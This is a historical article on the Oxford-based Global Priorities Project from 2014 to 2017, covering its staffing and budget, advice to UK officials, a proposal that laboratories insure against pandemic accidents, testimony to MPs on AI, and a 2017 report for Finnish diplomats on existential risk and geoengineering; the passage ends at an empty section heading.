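# The Global Priorities Project: existential risk policy work in Oxford, 2014 to 2017

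## What the project was and how it planned to influence policy

The Global Priorities Project was a small research and policy group in Oxford, active between 2014 and 2017. Its staff compared the world's problems to find where extra money or effort would do the most good, then tried to persuade governments and foundations of their conclusions. Much of their policy work concerned catastrophes that could kill a large part or all of humanity. Two larger organisations ran the project jointly: the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford.

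CEA takes its name from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others most. William MacAskill, one of CEA's co-founders, wrote in 2016 that the charity had until recently consisted of five largely autonomous teams. These included Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and the careers advice service 80,000 Hours. The Global Priorities Project was a newer addition. FHI was older than all of these, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of effective altruism*.

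Cause prioritisation means comparing whole problems with one another, such as global health with biological research. Katja Grace argued for it in *Cause prioritization research* in 2014 with a calculation. Philanthropists spend over $300 billion a year. If $5 million of research improved the use of 0.1% of that money ($300 million a year) by 5% for ten years, it would add the equivalent of $15 million a year, or $150 million in all, thirty times its cost. Grace defended these inputs only as not implausible, so the calculation shows how little such research would have to achieve to pay for itself and is no evidence that any research had achieved it. Grace also warned that many of the people interviewed for the overview belonged to the effective altruism movement, as Grace did, and that readers should discount their agreement accordingly. Cotton-Barratt, the project's researcher, was one of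 these interviewees.

The project's work also often refers to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risks, another frequent term, are risks of very severe harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild.

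The similarly named Global Priorities Institute was a separate, later University of Oxford research institute that existed from 2018 to 2025, going by the dates in its *History of GPI*.

### Founding and people

Work began in January 2014 with about three quarters of Owen Cotton-Barratt's time. *Conversation with Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Global Priorities Project* (Grace, 2014) describes the project as it stood on 24 March. Cotton-Barratt was its Lead Researcher, and he and a few part-time colleagues amounted to perhaps one and a half full-time staff. He found this hard to estimate because some of the meetings would have taken place anyway under another label. The project's costs were roughly one salary plus a share of office rent and administration, and FHI employed some of the contributors. Lack of money held the project back. It could not afford a second researcher, so it had not advertised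 for one and did not know how hard it would be to find a good one.

The project planned from the start to try many kinds of work and keep whatever seemed most valuable. Its two audiences were policy makers and philanthropists, and Cotton-Barratt had some access to moderately senior people in government. Within its first few months, the project had already moved some of its effort away from policy because other experiments looked worth running. Even so, by July *Special projects at the Centre for Effective Altruism* listed advice to the UK government among the project's activities.

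The project had very few staff throughout its first year. Niel Bowerman, a CEA co-founder who had done much of the early policy work, left in August 2014 to work on outreach. In December, in the discussion beneath Bowerman's *Effective Altruism Outreach needs your donations this Christmas!*, a colleague wrote that the dedicated staff consisted of one person working three quarters of full time. Bowerman announced there that Sebastian Farquhar, then at the consultancy McKinsey, would join in January 2015 as "director and project manager". According to *Seb Farquhar*, a biographical note on the movement's website, he joined CEA "to establish" the project, but it had already been running for a year without a full-time manager.

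For the first half of 2015, the project consisted of Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt, who also did some teaching. The philosopher Toby Ord, Rob Wiblin of CEA and Bowerman, who was by then an occasional helper, each gave a couple of hours a week on average. Giving What We Can's advertisement *Global Priorities Project is looking for a summer intern* (2015) shows how the pair divided the work. The cause prioritisation intern would work with Cotton-Barratt and the policy intern with Farquhar, whose two priorities were global catastrophic risk and effective governance. In July, Farquhar became Executive Director of CEA and cut his time on the project to half.

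### Five possible organisations

Around March 2015, Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt spent an evening answering questions from the public on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site. The project was a year old, and they had still not decided what kind of organisation it should become. *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project* lists five options: a think tank built around focused policy proposals, a think tank built around evaluating policy, a consultancy doing evaluations, an academic body that would try to establish prioritisation as a discipline, and a charity comparing causes. The list doesn't explain what each option had to offer, so that has to be pieced together from the work they were then trying out and from what they said elsewhere.

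The focused think tank was the most conventional of the five. Its staff would have worked out one narrow proposal in great detail and got lobby groups in that field to push it. Its appeal was that it would give officials something definite to adopt. A policy evaluation think tank would have worked on the methods officials already use to compare options, and one of the project's work-streams in 2015 was to suggest specific improvements to an existing evaluation framework. A better method could be worth more than any single proposal because it would carry over into every decision officials made with it, but success would be harder to see from outside. A consultancy would have sold much the same skill to clients. Decision-makers had begun to approach the project privately for free advice, which suggested some demand but did not show that they would pay.

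Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt argued for academic publication because society treats academic debate as the gold standard for hard intellectual questions. If the ideas stayed out of journals for some years, critics could reasonably say that good ideas would have been defended more strongly there. Cotton-Barratt had told Grace in 2014 that academic respectability would also attract more capable people who want to work at universities. He had added that a major benefit of the whole enterprise was "laying bricks", by which he meant developing methods for later researchers to use.

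As a charity comparing causes, the project would have served donors and foundations, who were probably its most receptive audience. But a commenter in the December 2014 discussion thought that GiveWell Labs, the arm of the charity evaluator GiveWell that looked for promising causes, already covered much of what the project could do. Just before he started, Farquhar's working hypothesis was that the project's biggest advantage lay in tools for policy.

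They planned to spend six months trying different routes to influence, then concentrate on the model that looked most effective. They would review this choice periodically and could change course, a practice they took from start-up companies. After finishing one kind of output, such as a short primer on a topic, they would give similar work lower priority so that their next project taught them about a different route. They were also beginning to track their time and ask readers for feedback. At that point, their most popular post had drawn about 1,000 page views in a year, and they had no figures for reports released as PDF files, which included some of their best work.

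This scheme was hard to reconcile with the founders' time horizon. Asked when they hoped to influence policy, they answered that 5 to 15 years was probably a better timescale than 1 to 3. They were so uncertain about future effects that work aimed at ten years ahead looked much like work aimed at twenty, and they expected much of the value of short-term work with officials to come from what they learned. If the longer timescale was right, six months of trials could not have shown which model changes policy most. The founders would have had to judge the models by whether officials replied, asked for more or came back with a question of their own. They also acknowledged that some routes were long shots, where one success might outweigh many failures, and that they could "never get a satisfactory sample size".

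The project faced another constraint whichever model it picked. Cotton-Barratt believed that effects on the far future matter a great deal, but also that speculative research persuades fewer people. He told Grace that if the project concentrated too hard on the long run, others would "write us off". So the group, whose deepest interest was the long-term future, had a tactical reason to spend part of its time on questions that officials already saw as their responsibility.

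### The budget and what two people could do

The 2015 appeal aimed to raise £100,000 by the end of May. The project wanted twelve months' running costs in reserve and needed another £20,000 to £25,000 to reach that. A third employee would cost £35,000 to £40,000 a year, including office space and other overheads. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt would not hire anyone without at least a further year's cost of the post set aside, because otherwise they could not offer credible job security. The target appears to come from adding two years of the new post to the missing reserve, which gives £90,000 to £105,000.

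They thought the most they could comfortably absorb was £150,000, enough for the reserve, two researchers and possibly an intern. They suggested that a donor might do better to give anything beyond that elsewhere. By the same arithmetic, two new posts with two years' cover each would have needed £160,000 to £185,000, so the £150,000 plan must have included less cover. For the cost of past work, they referred donors to the project's February 2015 strategy document, which gave unit costs for some of its outputs. They called these "very rough estimates" and distinguished the cost of outputs, such as reports, from the cost of outcomes, such as policy changes.

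With two people, the project could write short reports, keep up a modest number of contacts and do some academic work. They could not get through the hundreds of ideas they wanted to pursue, or the several person-years of work that only involved adapting finished research to a particular audience. They also had more introductions to people in government and foundations than they could follow up. Since joining just under two months earlier, Farquhar had watched for government consultations and parliamentary inquiries, but had found no priority ones where the project had enough to add. They had not approached the defence and security think tanks. They had some dealings with US policy and contacts in the EU, but no specific plans for other countries.

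With a general election due on 7 May 2015, British politicians and officials had little attention to spare, so the pair put off most UK outreach and spent the spring writing briefs and raising money. They expected the months after an election to be the best time to press for new policy. They also admitted that they had probably spent too little effort on the Opposition, given that they considered the race too close to call.

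The project did raise at least part of the money. In late 2014, *The Centre for Effective Altruism is hiring to fill five* invited only "expressions of interest" in a research post at the project. By October 2015, 80,000 Hours' *New opportunities to work in effective altruism* (2015) listed vacancies for a Director of Policy and a Research Fellow. The 2016 budget was £217,000, and the January appeal *Donations to Global Priorities Project matched for just two* reported that all but £21,000 was in hand. Less than half of the budget passed through CEA's project accounts. FHI bore a significant part of the cost, and the project expected a civil servant on secondment whose salary the state would partly pay.

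### Belonging to no one's field

When asked how they dealt with decision-makers, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt named a weakness that more money would not have fixed. The Global Priorities Project set out to compare all fields, so it did not "slot naturally into an existing community of decision-makers". Most policy groups belong to one field. A group that works only on biosafety, for example, gets to know the biosafety officials, attends their meetings and becomes familiar to them. Within the UK government alone, the project had business with the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, which also cover many fields, and with the departments for health and for international development. Outside government, it wanted to reach GiveWell, the World Health Organization and the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that commissions economists to rank ways of spending aid.

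With two staff, the project would have a few good relationships in each of many places. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt thought this was a good position for learning, because officials know things about their own work that outsiders would struggle to imagine. They wanted officials to help choose the questions as well as hear the answers. But it was a poor position for getting a policy adopted, and they said the project might end up "too weak to push new policy on our own".

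The project planned to find a promising idea, work out the details, and then persuade an organisation that already specialised in the area to take it forward. This suited a group of two, since the specialists already had the contacts and the standing. But it put the hardest step outside the project's control, because a specialist group had its own agenda and would have to want the proposal enough to use its influence with officials to promote it. If the policy then passed, it would be hard to tell how much the project had contributed.

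When they dealt with officials directly, they tried to find out what those officials were struggling with and to write something very short that would help. One contact in central government, for instance, had told them that decision-makers still did not really understand discount rates, the rates at which analysts mark down future costs and benefits, despite all the academic work on the subject. The contact said a clear how-to note to pass around would be useful. They also thought it very important to get paper copies into people's offices.

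Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt did not claim to know whether handing proposals on would work. They acknowledged that they might have to narrow their scope because it was difficult to maintain relationships across so many fields. They also saw this difficulty as a reason to persist, since it might explain why so few others were attempting broad comparisons. That is a fair argument for the value of the work if someone can do it, but it gives no reason to expect that two people could. The pair had also not looked closely at how others managed. They had talked to a few think tanks about particular matters such as fundraising but had not modelled the project on any of them, and when a questioner raised this, they agreed that they might have "underinvested in this area".

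## Advising the UK government and informing the public

In Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt's experience, UK officials mostly meant well and wanted to use the right models but had very little time to read. The project therefore wrote short notes about problems the officials already had and delivered them on paper. As an example, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt cited work they had already done this way on the National Risk Assessment, the government's classified ranking of civil emergencies by likelihood and impact.

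The ranking was a natural target for advice, since officials were already comparing very different problems on one scale. According to the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*, they had also built a broader National Security Risk Assessment on top of it, which looked 20 years ahead and gave most weight to the likelier and more damaging risks. Pandemic influenza was placed in the top tier. A method like this can in principle handle human extinction, but a very unlikely event ranks high only if the impact scale keeps rising beyond an ordinary national disaster. If impact scores are capped at that level, a pandemic that kills billions scores no higher than one that kills a few hundred thousand, and it ranks lower because it is less likely. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt did not describe their suggestions, and because the assessment is classified, outsiders cannot check whether officials changed anything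 in response.

The proposed how-to note on discount rates was still an idea in early 2015. It would have explained a technical choice with large consequences. A loss of £100 million a century from now counts as about £5 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year, but as £37 million at 1%. An official who picks the rate without understanding it may have decided whether a long-term safeguard is worth buying before examining the safeguard.

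### The brief on new technologies

Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt cited the Future of Humanity Institute's *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) as an example of writing that suited policy-makers. The twelve-page brief, whose seven authors included Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill, Bowerman and Cotton-Barratt, discussed four technologies: synthetic biology, geoengineering (deliberately altering the Earth's climate), small-scale manufacturing that needs no factory, and artificial intelligence able to reason across every domain that humans can. Nuclear weapons require rare materials that governments can control, but the brief warned that these technologies, once developed, might be within reach of small states or even terrorist groups. It also argued that governments could not learn by trial and error, because the first error might kill hundreds of millions of people.

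The authors gave several reasons why governments had done so little about such a great danger. Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good. Every country benefits, whoever pays, so each is tempted to leave the cost to others. People tend to focus on types of disaster that have already happened, and these had not. Regulation would impose costs on a few industries, which would lobby against it, while the benefits would be spread thinly and go unnoticed as long as the rules worked. Many of the beneficiaries were children or not yet born, so they could not vote.

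The authors also estimated the annual value of insuring against a technological catastrophe. World output was then about $70 trillion a year. With no growth and a 3% discount rate, all future output is worth $70 trillion divided by 0.03, or about $2,300 trillion, which they rounded down to $2,000 trillion. They assumed a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a century, spread evenly to give 0.1% a year, and assumed that it would destroy a tenth of that value. Multiplying $2,000 trillion by 0.1% and then by a tenth gives $200 billion a year.

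The weak point is the 10% figure, which came from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks. FHI itself had published the survey, and people who go to such a conference probably worry more than most. The discount rate matters too. Without the rounding, a rate of 1% would give $700 billion a year and a rate of 6% about $117 billion. Even if the survey figure were a hundred times too high, the answer would still be $2 billion a year. A more serious limitation for an official is that the $200 billion is the value of removing the whole risk, and the paper gives no estimate of how much of it any particular policy would remove.

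They made sixteen proposals. Some were for learning more, such as adding these technologies to national risk registers and commissioning an independent review like the Stern Review, the UK government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change. Others were for institutional changes, such as setting up a confidential contact point where scientists could report safety worries, or introducing formal accountability to future generations. The longer-term ideas included government oversight of public funding for the riskiest research, screening of orders by companies that make DNA, forecasting tournaments, vaccines adaptable to new diseases, and subsidised virtual environments for testing AI. The list was long for busy readers, few of whom would have had the power to act on more than two or three items.

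Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued in *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies* that policymakers must take account of unlikely events that could end humanity. Their six-page chapter appeared in the annual report of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, so at least one senior adviser thought the subject fit for a government publication.

### Making laboratories insure against a pandemic

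One of the sixteen proposals was to require institutes doing dangerous research to insure against catastrophic accidents. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues worked on it for about three more years. It had the qualities they looked for in a policy idea, because the public had not already made up its mind on the question and the proposal did not sound outlandish.

*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) responded to a dispute over experiments that made bird flu more transmissible. Supporters thought the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, while opponents thought it might start one. The US government paused funding for such research in 2014 and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which quantified the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words. The paper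 proposed estimating the risk alone, converting it into a sum of money and adding that sum to the cost of the grant, instead of weighing risks directly against benefits. The scientists who review grant applications already judge uncertain benefits against known costs, so they could carry on as before, using a cost that included the risk.

They offered two ways of setting the price. The law could make a laboratory liable for the damage from an accident, even if nobody had been negligent, and require it to buy insurance against that liability. Alternatively, a public body could assess the risk and charge the laboratory directly, much like a tax on pollution.

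An insurer sets a premium by multiplying the chance of an accident by the payout, then adding something for costs, profit and uncertainty. The payout needs a ceiling, because no insurer could survive a claim for a global pandemic. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Cotton-Barratt said that cover might reach tens or perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, while the losses could run into trillions. Farquhar and colleagues gave no accident probability, so the ones below are invented. The example uses a payout ceiling of $100 billion, an accident that does $2 trillion of damage, and no margin for the insurer.

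| Assumed chance of the accident in a year | Annual premium with the ceiling | Expected damage to the world in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $200 million |

In every row the premium covers a twentieth of the expected damage. Suppose a laboratory in the middle row could halve its risk by spending $2 million a year. Expected damage would fall by $10 million a year, but the laboratory's premium would fall by only $500,000, so it would have no financial reason to do it. Farquhar and colleagues argued that a high enough ceiling would still make laboratories more careful than they are now. This is true, since laboratories now pay nothing for this risk, but the ceiling would have to be very high to make the incentive the right size. A public body could avoid this problem by charging the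 full $20 million without promising to pay anything out.

The rows also differ by a factor of a hundred, which is about as wide as the real disagreement. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that published estimates of the risk varied by a few orders of magnitude. He and his co-authors hoped that the profit motive would push insurers towards accuracy. When insurers compete, the one that most underestimates the risk tends to win the contract and then lose money on it, so an experienced insurer will avoid quoting too low.

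A British accident showed why they wanted liability without proof of negligence. In 2007 the foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a research site at Pirbright through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not show that any one party had been negligent. The government paid for slaughtering the animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. In his early notes on the policy, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the outbreak could have been far worse, since one in 2001 had cost £8 billion.

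The argument for requiring insurance is that liability alone gives a university too little reason to guard against catastrophe. Many universities cover their own losses, which works for ordinary accidents. But a university with a few billion pounds of assets cannot pay for a catastrophe costing hundreds of billions, so it has no financial reason to care how much losses grow beyond the point of bankruptcy. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The closest precedent was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required US nuclear operators to buy as much cover as the market would sell them. In its later form, the act also requires operators to jointly cover more than $10 billion of further losses. They do not have to set the money aside in advance, however, which Farquhar and colleagues saw as a large uninsured risk across the whole industry.

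Some objections have decent answers. Insurance would raise the cost of research that may save lives, but *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) recommended that government increase research budgets to compensate. The three reasoned that the public already carries the risk, so this would only make a hidden subsidy explicit. Wiblin objected that scientists would pay for the harm they might do without earning anything from the good. Cotton-Barratt replied that public and charitable grants exist to reward the good. An insured laboratory might also take less care, but having to pay the first part of any claim itself would give it a reason to be careful.

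Other objections are harder to answer. Laboratories might conceal accidents to keep their premiums down. Farquhar and colleagues suggested forbidding insurers to raise premiums after an accident, but this would also stop insurers from using some of the best evidence about which laboratories are dangerous. The market would be small and the modelling expensive, so insurers might not offer cover. Terrorism insurance exists despite similar difficulties, but attempts at compulsory cover for environmental damage had struggled to sustain a healthy market.

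Insurance also does little about misuse. If a terrorist used published results to cause a pandemic, a court would struggle to hold the original laboratory responsible. The Gryphon analysts thought the risk from malicious use was at least as large as the risk from accidents. If so, compulsory insurance would put no price on at least half of the risk. A public charge could cover both risks, but the assessors would have no money at stake, and politicians or laboratories could pressure them.

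When *Requiring liability insurance for dual-use research with potentially catastrophic consequences* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader raised two further worries. The first was that dangerous research might move abroad, although the reader thought the dominance of English-speaking countries in science would limit this. Farquhar and colleagues later suggested that leading journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing. The reader was more concerned that legislators would pass a law that barely resembled the one economists had designed. The reply was that insurance is fairly robust to bad drafting, because a safe laboratory should always be able to find cheap cover. This assumes a working insurance market, which is the most doubtful part of the proposal.

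In the 2016 working paper, the three researchers declined to choose between insurance and a public charge. Two years later, Cotton-Barratt still called the scheme a preliminary idea, and when Wiblin asked whether victims outside Britain could claim, he did not know. The project had developed the proposal further than most of its ideas, from a line in a brief to a journal article, but the proposal was still some way from a draft law.

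### *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* and the car-crash comparison

The project also wrote for the general public, most visibly in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report produced with the Global Challenges Foundation. Farquhar introduced the report in HuffPost and defined its subject as events that might kill a tenth of the world's population. Its recommendations included smaller nuclear stockpiles, planning by the World Health Organization and governments for exceptionally bad pandemics, and a ban in rich countries on new coal power stations without carbon capture. It also called for research into ways to recover from a catastrophe, such as alternative sources of food.

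Farquhar wrote in his article that if the Stern Review was right to use a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a person was five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is about 9.5%, because the chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 90.5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 0.1% figure cannot support strong conclusions. Nicholas Stern's team needed a number because economists discount future benefits partly for the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy them. They assumed 0.1% rather than deriving it from a study of pandemics, wars or asteroids. Farquhar's "if" was therefore essential, because without it the comparison presents a modelling assumption as a finding.

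The article also made it easy to confuse two kinds of event, because it opened with catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity and then used a probability for extinction. Its comparison with car crashes implies that a person's risk of dying in one is about 0.02% a year. If the 0.1% applied to a catastrophe that killed one person in ten, each person's risk of dying in it would be 0.01% a year, half the risk from cars. The 2014 brief could cause the same confusion, because its figure was also 0.1% a year, but for a global catastrophe and from a different source.

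The Centre for Effective Altruism wrote in *Fundraising for 2017* (2016) that national television, radio and more than 150 newspapers worldwide had covered the report. It did not list the newspapers, and a count of them cannot show whether readers remembered anything beyond the car crash.

### Claims of influence in London and Washington

In the same fundraising appeal, CEA described advising governments, mostly in private. Staff had advised the Department for International Development, which ran Britain's foreign aid, on making cost-effectiveness a bigger factor in choosing and planning projects, and on how much priority to give pandemics. They had also advised the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy on the long-term implications of AI. CEA believed that its policy work might have helped officials set priorities "affecting billions of annual spending". The billions are the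 budgets those officials influenced, and CEA did not estimate how much spending had changed. It based its view on conversations with colleagues in policy roles and named no official or government document that could confirm it, so the claims may be true but rest on CEA's own account.

CEA's claim about AI is easier to test, because part of the advice was public. CEA reported that it had advised the UK and US governments, and that one of its recommendations, a standing body to monitor AI, was likely to be implemented. It said others had recommended this too, but did not specify which government would create the body.

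The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. The project submitted written evidence jointly with FHI, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Future of Life Institute. Cotton-Barratt appeared before the committee on 24 May as a research fellow of FHI, according to its *Oral evidence* (2016). He told the MPs that AI researchers, when surveyed, put the date by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He thought it was too early to legislate for human-level AI, but that rules made now should still work if the systems became far more capable. He also wanted government to support research on making AI act in line with human interests.

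Matt Warman, an MP, asked whether AI needed its own council like the one the government was planning for data science ethics. Cotton-Barratt answered that data science was probably about the right level for the time being, and that the question might need another look in a few years. Cotton-Barratt, the project's own researcher, did not press for a standing AI body when asked, so if the project urged the committee to back one, it did so in the joint written evidence or in private.

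The MPs went further than he had. Their report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published on 12 October 2016, called for a Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. The commission would examine the social, ethical and legal implications of AI, according to the committee's press notice, carried in WiredGov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016) describes it as a standing body, which fits CEA's description. Stevens & Bolton's *Select committee report on robotics and AI* notes that its members would include lawyers, social scientists and philosophers as well as technical experts.

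However, a select committee can only make recommendations. The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*, after CEA had published its forecast in December 2016. In November 2017 ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body inside government. It covered data as well as AI, so its scope was closer to Cotton-Barratt's cautious answer in May 2016 than to the commission the MPs had asked for.

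It would be hard to credit the project with either body. Nick Jennings, a witness from the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, had told the MPs on the same day that the Warnock Commission, which led to Britain's regulator for fertility treatment and embryo research, was a good model. The committee also took evidence from research funders, engineers and campaigners, several of whom wanted standards or closer oversight. CEA itself conceded that policy has many contributors, that results take years, and that it is hard to tell what would have happened otherwise. Showing that the project made the difference would require evidence that the MPs would have left the commission out without the joint submission.

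## Producing the 2017 report on existential risk for diplomats

The Finnish foreign ministry paid the Global Priorities Project to work out what diplomats could do about existential risk. The project's staff advised officials in London and Washington mostly in private, but they published their work for Finland as *Existential Risk* (2017). Farquhar was the lead author, with Cotton-Barratt, John Halstead, Stefan Schubert, Haydn Belfield and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They held three workshops, in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki, and more than 50 researchers and policy-makers helped them choose among the proposals.

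They launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London on 3 February 2017, according to the University of Oxford's announcement, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017). The project was dissolving at about the same time.

### Why states do too little about extinction

*Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* starts its ethical argument with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second prevents all later generations from existing. The report argues that with so much at stake, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction is worth a great deal. It adds that people reasonably disagree about ethics and that nobody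 should be overconfident in this argument.

Their other argument is less philosophical. Governments already accept that they owe later generations fair treatment, and extinction would leave those generations with nothing. Some governments have looked as far as a million years ahead when planning nuclear waste storage.

The 2014 brief had already described protection from catastrophe as a global public good. The 2017 report put more weight on the benefits to future generations. To use invented numbers, suppose a country with 1% of the world's population spends $1 billion on a safeguard worth $20 billion to the world. Its own share of the benefit is about $200 million. If three quarters of that goes to people not yet born, its living citizens get only $50 million in benefits from the $1 billion spent. A government can tax everyone in its country to pay for public goods, but nobody can tax every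 country, because a treaty binds only the states that agree to it.

In a 1992 experiment, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The 2017 report predicted that officials would be similarly insensitive to the difference between a large disaster and the end of humanity.

The report cites the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, as evidence that states can overcome these obstacles. The treaty came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage to the ozone layer, and nearly every state has ratified it. It has no central enforcement body, and the generation that paid for it will not enjoy many of the benefits. Even so, scientists expect the ozone layer to recover fully by the middle of this century.

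Government action on ozone shows that states sometimes pay to protect future generations. It is a weaker precedent for extinction risks, because governments acted after scientists had measured real harm. *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* conceded that many existential risks may be much harder to deal with. It added that international action often follows a shared trauma, which in the case of existential risks might come too late to help.

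### From 107 ideas to three

The search for proposals began with a meeting in Oxford on 8 and 9 February 2016, attended by twenty academics and policy-makers from the UK, the US, Germany, Finland and Sweden. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, they came up with more than 140 objectives for the next five to ten years. They ranked three highest: side events at conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. The authors then added their own ideas and some from a joint session with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk that June. They counted only 107 proposals in all, perhaps because they had already merged similar ones.

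The team first removed proposals that duplicated others, were too general to imply a course of action, were so specific that only one actor could pursue them, or had little to do with the international community. Each team member then scored the rest alone, in random order, on how hard they would be to carry out, how much good they would do, and how many resources were already going to them. The team kept the top fifteen, plus two that narrowly missed the cut but represented categories of idea otherwise missing from the list.

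Scoring the ideas separately stops a confident colleague from swaying the others. But the scorers all belonged to one small team, and they did not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell whether the fifteenth idea scored clearly higher than the sixteenth.

The team assessed how each of the 17 remaining ideas would work, how large its effect might be, how long it would take and which institutions it would involve. They dropped international agreements on emergency stockpiles because fair distribution might be hard to ensure in a catastrophe and large stockpiles might not be worth the cost. They also dropped a proposal to have one team search for ways an institution could fail while a second team tried to fix them, because so much of the necessary information is confidential. They rejected the laboratory insurance proposal as more a matter for synthetic biologists than for diplomats. They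 combined four other ideas, including training for diplomats and a UN centre for existential risk, into a single proposal to build international attention.

That left six. The authors dropped the idea of an agreement between publishers to withhold dangerous research, since export controls might make it unnecessary. They reduced the World Bank's new pandemic fund to a side note. The fund offered $500 million of insurance and at most $100 million in cash, while the response to Ebola and the recovery from it had cost $7 billion. Last, they abandoned the idea of a dramatic increase in research funding "after workshop feedback", though they had marked it for full development. They did not describe the feedback, which is frustrating because they argued throughout the report that research on these risks was urgent.

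The authors acknowledged that they had not surveyed the possibilities comprehensively and that a different group would probably have produced different ideas. Some proposals might need a single expert in both existential risk and the relevant field, and the lack of one may have led to errors. The Future of Humanity Institute noted that participants at the February workshop favoured raising awareness and funding research over direct measures such as larger food reserves, possibly a bias reflecting their own expertise. The filters also selected for things diplomats could do, so the final three proposals are not a ranking of the best ways to prevent extinction.

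The 2017 report included AI among the leading risks. It cited expert forecasts much like those Cotton-Barratt had given the MPs, but warned that the sample was small and probably biased. None of the shortlisted ideas in its appendix is specific to AI. This may be because the team's rules excluded ideas that mattered mainly to one research community, and many proposals for making AI safe were aimed at AI researchers. The report's examples of machines outperforming people were chess and searching data, whereas by late 2026 AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures and often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

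### Rules for research on cooling the planet

Solar radiation management means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. The authors expected governments to be tempted by it because it was the only known way to lower temperatures both quickly and cheaply. Warming lags emissions by 25 to 50 years, so cutting emissions cannot lower temperatures quickly.

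If solar geoengineering were masking a lot of warming with a thick layer of particles, and a war or pandemic stopped the programme for more than a few months, the planet would warm very fast. Countries might also disagree about how much to cool the planet, act alone, or try to reverse what a neighbour had done.

No treaty dealt specifically with geoengineering. The field was tiny, with about $11 million of research funding in 2013, and most of the work was done on computers, but some scientists wanted to run tests outdoors. The report recommended that diplomats learn about the subject with a view to developing codes of conduct or regulation. Computer modelling would need no legal regime, while field tests that might harm other countries could need international rules. The report took no position on rules for actual use. Rules written too early might not fit the technology, but if governments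 waited, somebody might want to use it before any rules existed.

The report acknowledged doubts about its own proposal, since even discussing governance might weaken the will to cut emissions, and bad rules could block useful research or fail to stop reckless projects. It suggested a public agreement that the technology is no excuse for continued emissions, which would be easy to sign but hard to enforce.

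By 2026 the temptation to use geoengineering had grown much faster than the rules governing it. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day summit that October, where more than 250 people discussed deliberate intervention in the climate and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Whitney Peterson and Shuchi Talati, who attended for a group that works on governance, wrote in DSG's *Big ambitions, bigger questions* that they left with mixed feelings about the field's direction. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) warned that states and companies increasingly seemed to be seeking a strategic edge while governance lagged.

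A UN Environment Programme working paper came close to the project's position in May 2026. It found that solar geoengineering was not currently a viable response to climate change but considered continued research under global oversight prudent. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports that a group of legal, social and natural scientists rejected that view in November. They argue that international law requires states not to develop the technology at all. Their best argument is that a small experiment cannot reveal what full-scale cooling would do to the climate, and by the time a full-scale one did, people would already be living with the consequences. Hundreds of researchers had earlier backed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding of research into the technology.

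The 2017 report's answer was that rejecting geoengineering too early could be as risky as using it too early. The critics are right that research cannot prove full-scale cooling safe, but it might expose dangers in a particular scheme before a desperate government tries it. How useful that would be depends on whether a ban would hold as temperatures rise. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports one researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If that is correct, the project's worry about a lone actor is less serious, but disputes between major powers remain a concern.

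### Exercises for engineered pandemics

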